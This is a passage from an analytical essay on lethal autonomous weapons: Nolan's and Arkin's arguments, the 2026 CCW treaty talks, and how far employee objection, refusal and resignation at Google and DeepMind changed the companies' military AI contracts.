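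The best reply to Nolan is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), which compares machines with actual soldiers, who get frightened, tired and angry. In a US Army survey in Iraq in 2006, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. A robot does not need to protect its own life, so it could hold its fire until someone shot at it. It would then spare the hunters in Nolan's example without having to identify them.

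This is a good answer to the example, but commanders would have to accept losing machines and letting some real insurgents escape, and many will want weapons that attack first. Arkin's argument shows that some autonomous weapons could be safer than soldiers in some situations, while Nolan's argument is about the weapons that armies are likely to build. Neither Arkin nor Nolan has data from actual use that would settle the matter.

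Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. The laws of war already forbid attacks that do not distinguish between combatants and civilians, and they bind the commander who launches the weapon. In her slides *Why we must ban autonomous weapons*, Nolan objects that these laws are "far too complex for machines". But a machine doesn't have to understand the law if its commander uses it only where its effects will be lawful, such as against warships far from any civilian vessel. If a machine can't tell hunters from insurgents, sending it into an area where people hunt may already be illegal.

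The weakness in the states' position is that a commander can follow this rule only by knowing what the weapon will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes firmer rules, partly for this reason. It would forbid autonomous weapons that target people and allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon, but a tank's military status doesn't change. These rules fit Nolan's technical case better than a complete ban does, because her arguments are most convincing where the weapon has to assess people.

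Some of Nolan's objections would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers. In her slides, she asks whether it is acceptable to delegate killing to a machine that has no empathy and can't decide anything "in any meaningful way". Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, calls this a moral red line and says it is "not something that you can fix with better technology" (NPR's *Killer robots* (2026)).

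### A ban or a limit on force

In 2019 Nolan wanted a treaty, like the one on chemical weapons, to outlaw weapons that humans did not control remotely. She told Benson, in *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, that a despot would find a few engineers and a fleet of machines easier to manage than an army. She also argued that the powers developing these weapons would gain no lasting advantage, since other countries would soon build or buy them, as happened with drones. Every state therefore has a reason to want a ban that everyone obeys, but also a reason to keep building until the others stop.

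By 2023 she was describing a narrower measure, telling Screaming in the Cloud that most people in her field favoured limiting the force that one autonomous weapon, or all of those in a region, could use. Such a limit would reduce the damage from a fault that spreads across a fleet. If the machines in a region carry only 20 missiles between them, no bug can make them fire 1,000. But a limit on force does little about mistaken identity, because one missile is enough to kill the hunters.

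The limit may also be easier to enforce than a ban. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from the outside whether a person or a program gives the order to fire. If turning a drone into an autonomous weapon is just a software problem, as Nolan says, a government could hide the conversion or wait until the inspectors had left. Chemical weapons, by contrast, leave stockpiles and factories to inspect. Nothing suggests that Nolan has given up on a ban, and a treaty could include both measures.

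### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A review conference in December 2021 failed to open negotiations, as Human Rights Watch's *killer robots military powers stymie ban* (2021) reported. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

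The experts worked on a draft from 2024 under a Dutch chair. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that in September 2025 they were still debating the meaning of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". At that session 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft, and a year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

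The July 2026 draft addressed several of Nolan's technical complaints. Besides the controls on human judgement, it called for tests in realistic and varied conditions and for weapons that were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also prohibited using a weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but regretted that it did not ban targeting people.

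The United States and Russia opposed the text at the September session, and on the last day diplomats doubted that it would pass (Le Poidevin, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The experts adopted a report that included the definition, but only after weakening it. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered it a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

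That left the decision to the review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). One was Ireland, whose government Nolan had urged in 2019 to take a stronger line, though there is no evidence that she influenced its decision to join the proposal. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead.

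Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

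The members agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on landmines did that in the 1990s and had a treaty by 1997, without the United States, Russia or China. An autonomous weapons treaty made the same way would probably not bind the countries most able to build such weapons.

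## What objecting, refusing, quitting and speaking out can achieve

Nolan tried to change Google's plans from inside, then resigned, and later campaigned for a treaty. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) calls any attempt to change an organisation one objects to "voice", and leaving it "exit". Managers have more reason to listen to people who might leave, but people who have left can no longer argue in meetings. Hirschman also saw that some people leave so they can keep arguing. An official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it, and may oppose the war more freely from outside the government.

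### Nolan's steps

Employees can object in several ways, and Nolan used most of them.

| Form of dissent | What it involves | What Nolan did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Telling managers or colleagues that the work is wrong | Spoke to senior staff from late 2017 and signed the open letter |
| Refusal of a task | Staying in the job but declining particular work | Said she could not work on Maven, though no account describes her turning down an assignment and staying on |
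| Resignation | Leaving, with or without giving reasons | Left in June 2018 |
| Public criticism | Arguing against the company in the open | Spoke to The New York Times in October 2018 and to other outlets later |
| Whistleblowing | Disclosing hidden wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it | Described Google's request to her own team |

Nolan is a whistleblower only in a loose sense. Google had not publicly disclosed its request to her team, but by October 2018 the press had already covered the Maven contract and the dispute over the air gap. The people who gave Google's emails to reporters are clearer examples of whistleblowers, and there is no evidence that she was one of them.

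In 2018 Nolan also founded TechWontBuildIt Dublin, a group for technology workers concerned about their industry's ethics, according to her ICRAC biography. The group gave people at different companies a way to discuss these concerns, although members would still have to keep their employers' secrets. It is unclear whether it changed any company's decisions.

Nolan told Mozilla that no individual can stop a large corporation from doing what it wants, but that she had "the power to walk away and not contribute to it", and the power to speak about it. Resigning would end her own contribution, whatever Google did next. The result of speaking out was harder to predict. After she talked to The New York Times, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots contacted her and invited her to the United Nations.

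### Refusing without resigning

In early 2018, a group of cloud engineers refused to build the air-gap feature, and admiring colleagues called them the "Group of Nine." One person told Bloomberg that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature. Another said the group had reduced the feature's scope. Bloomberg's sources would not name the nine, and nothing shows that Nolan was among them.

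The nine engineers had more immediate leverage than most of the people who signed the letter, because Google wanted a specific piece of work from them. Bloomberg's sources believed that the boycott helped set off the larger protests. Those sources were current and former employees, and some may have sympathised with the engineers, so they could have overstated the boycott's influence.

However, as Bloomberg pointed out, Google could easily have given the work to other engineers. It did eventually build an air-gapped cloud, and in April 2025 it announced that the US government had authorised the product for secret and top-secret data. The nine therefore delayed the product, which may have hurt Google's chances of winning JEDI, though Google was so far behind Amazon and Microsoft that it might have lost anyway.

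### What workers do, and what activists think works

Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide*, searched American newspapers for protests and other actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Of the 11,859 articles found, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions up to March 2025. Anonymous leaks to the press and passive internal protests, such as petitions and forum discussions, each made up 22 per cent of the actions, and lawsuits made up 16 per cent. Resignations began to feature only after 2015.

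Abdalla also asked current and recent employees who had taken part in such actions to compare 37 kinds of action. They looked at four at a time and chose the ones with the most and least impact, and did the same for risk. An action's score is the share of times they chose it as "most" minus the share they chose it as "least". An action chosen as most impactful half the time and least impactful a tenth of the time would score 0.4.

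The activists rated quitting as one of the riskiest things a worker could do, but ranked it in the lower half for impact. They thought quitting in protest, whether inside the company or publicly, was much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. Leaks scored high for impact, and public leaks scored higher than anonymous ones for both impact and risk. If the activists are right, resigning in June and then saying nothing would have exposed Nolan to most of the risk and had little effect.

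These ratings are weak evidence about what works. Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and they judged impact from experience rather than measuring it. The ratings were highly consistent, but activists in the same movement may share the same mistakes.

The newspaper figures also depend on what editors choose to print. Leaks to reporters are likely to become news, but quiet resignations hardly ever do. Only about 40 per cent of the actions also appear in another database of protests by technology workers, so either list alone misses many actions. Google and Microsoft may also differ from other companies. Abdalla notes, for example, that climate protests seem more common at Amazon.

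### How long the concessions of 2018 lasted

Google's employees won a decision not to renew the Maven contract and a published promise not to build AI for weapons. The promise lasted six years and eight months. On 4 February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post announcing new principles that no longer ruled out weapons or surveillance, according to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026).

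Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying that Google had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks. That may be true of the general test, but the 2018 document also listed things Google would not do, and Google removed that list from the new one. Employees could hold the company to a ban on weapons much more easily than to a promise to weigh benefits against risks.

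In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to news reports quoted in Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the contract states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan of Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain a guarantee, missing from Google's, against some domestic surveillance.

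The 2018 protests had some lasting influence. In March 2026, The New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and feared that it might back out again. That February, a year after removing its pledge on weapons, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. Records seen by Bloomberg News showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources.

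Companies have also made it harder for staff to undo a contract. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud agreement with Israel. Its terms, described in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), did not allow the companies to shut down their services or deny them to particular government bodies. Under a contract like that, employees have little to gain by persuading their managers after the company has signed.

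### Two resignations from Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to prevent the Pentagon agreement. He thought Google would not care if 100 ordinary engineers quit, but might listen to a few people it would struggle to replace. He focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to oppose any deal that crossed their red lines.

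Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for the contract. It required human control over each use of force and barred the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation. Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but Turner says they never answered him. Google signed the contract, and he left on 9 June.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in DeepMind's London office, worked on making electricity grids more efficient. She had objected to Project Nimbus since August 2025. She said that a senior manager refused her request to discuss it at a team meeting, and that the company deleted articles she had posted internally if they contained the word "genocide".

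Liguori also signed a letter against the Pentagon deal. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she stopped work the day after the news of the agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a BBC report that other DeepMind staff had recently resigned or were about to leave.

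As with Nolan, much of this account comes from the person who left. Turner admits that readers can't verify his descriptions of private conversations. But The New York Times reported on his petition, and after Turner approached him, Dean publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, an AI company in a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Whether they would have done more by staying

Hirschman worried that the people who care most about an organisation's faults are often the first to leave, which makes the organisation less likely to improve. Google seems to have lost only a few such people in 2018, since about a dozen resigned in the spring, while some 4,000 signed the letter. But a movement depends more on its organisers than on any one signatory, and two prominent campaigners against Maven, Meredith Whittaker and Liz Fong-Jones, left Google in 2019.

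Employees who stay may still lose their voice, however. Google fired dozens of workers in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus. Turner stayed for months and had unusual access to executives, yet the agreement contained none of the binding limits he wanted. He thinks this disproves the argument that ethical employees should stay to steer the company, and asks when they would succeed if they could not win a single binding term on autonomous weapons.

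One contract is not enough to settle this, especially one that Google signed under heavy government pressure. The ethics review of the drone contest suggests that people inside Google can still stop some projects. Turner infers from the weak contract that Dean never threatened to leave, but Dean could have threatened to leave and still failed to get stronger terms. Dean left in August 2026 to start a company, and no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

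Hirschman's worry applies most to organisers and to people like Dean, whose departure would be a serious loss. It is less persuasive in Nolan's case, because she had already made her objections known and Google could have found another engineer for her team. She gave up some influence inside the company by leaving, but she could then speak to reporters and diplomats.

### What had changed since 2018

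Nolan had heard of Maven months before most of her colleagues. Turner and Liguori knew less than she did about how the military would use their work. Turner learned of the 2026 agreement from a group chat and says Google never announced it internally. Even someone who read the whole contract would not know how the Pentagon used the AI on its classified networks.

The technology also makes responsibility harder to assign. Researchers who improve a general model improve it for both students and military planners. They may not intend any military use, but they contribute more to what the Pentagon receives than someone who maintains storage for Gmail. Nolan made the broad claim that working for Google meant contributing to its military projects. That claim is therefore more plausible for DeepMind's researchers in 2026 than it was for most of Google's staff in 2018.

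More than 600 Google employees signed the April 2026 letter, and the total later reached about 1,000, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Fortune. The 2018 letter had four times as many signatures, from a workforce less than half the size. Laura Nolan told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees' position, and that Google had made organising harder by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. The DeepMind researcher added that some staff did not know about the 2026 letter. The smaller number of signatures does not necessarily mean that fewer employees objected.

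Google did not depend on military revenue. Maven brought in about $10 million a year, less than 0.01% of the roughly $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2018. Potential military revenue has grown since then. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $54.6 billion for a single group working on autonomous warfare. But Alphabet's revenue has also grown, to more than $400 billion a year.

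Google had more to fear from the government in 2026. When Anthropic refused to accept "any lawful use" of its models, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. A judge later called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", but other companies had already seen how the government could punish a refusal. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted similar terms, so Google could also say it was following the rest of the industry.

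Nolan left Google partly because she expected to speak more freely outside it. Liguori spoke out although she had signed an agreement never to disparage the company, even after leaving, and feared that it would sue her. According to Breese, a Google executive told British staff in early November 2026 that the company would not enforce the non-disparagement clause against former employees who criticised it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that new employees will not face such restrictions but existing contracts remain unchanged.

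Current staff must therefore rely on Google to keep its word. British law already prevents employers from using contracts to block legally protected whistleblowing, but criticism of a lawful military contract may not qualify. Even so, the October resignations prompted British staff to check their contracts and protest, and within weeks they won a concession on speech, though not on military work.

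### Whether employees should decide

Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. It has also called providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms a responsible way to support national security. Hassabis argues that the world has become more dangerous, that nobody can assume democratic values will prevail, and that companies therefore need to work with governments.

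Elected governments have a better claim than employees to set military policy, because voters can remove a president but not Google's engineers. A private supplier that could veto individual operations would have power over decisions that belong to officials. The protesters also did not speak for all of Google, since about 95 per cent of its full-time staff did not sign the 2018 letter.

This argument is stronger against a company controlling how an army uses what it has bought than against a company refusing to sell to it. It also assumes that elected representatives have decided what is lawful, and with new technology they often haven't. Legal experts told Fortune that laws written before AI analysis was possible let American agencies buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance. Turner's proposal allowed for this by letting Google retire its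 restrictions if Congress passed substantial legislation on these uses.

Nolan withheld her own work and tried to persuade people who were free to ignore her, neither of which could override an elected government. Turner wanted to use one scientist's importance to change a whole company's decision, which is harder to defend on democratic grounds. But if he had succeeded, Google would only have declined a sale. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies in its agreements for classified networks. With seven others available, a refusal by Google would have done little to stop the government from carrying out its policy.
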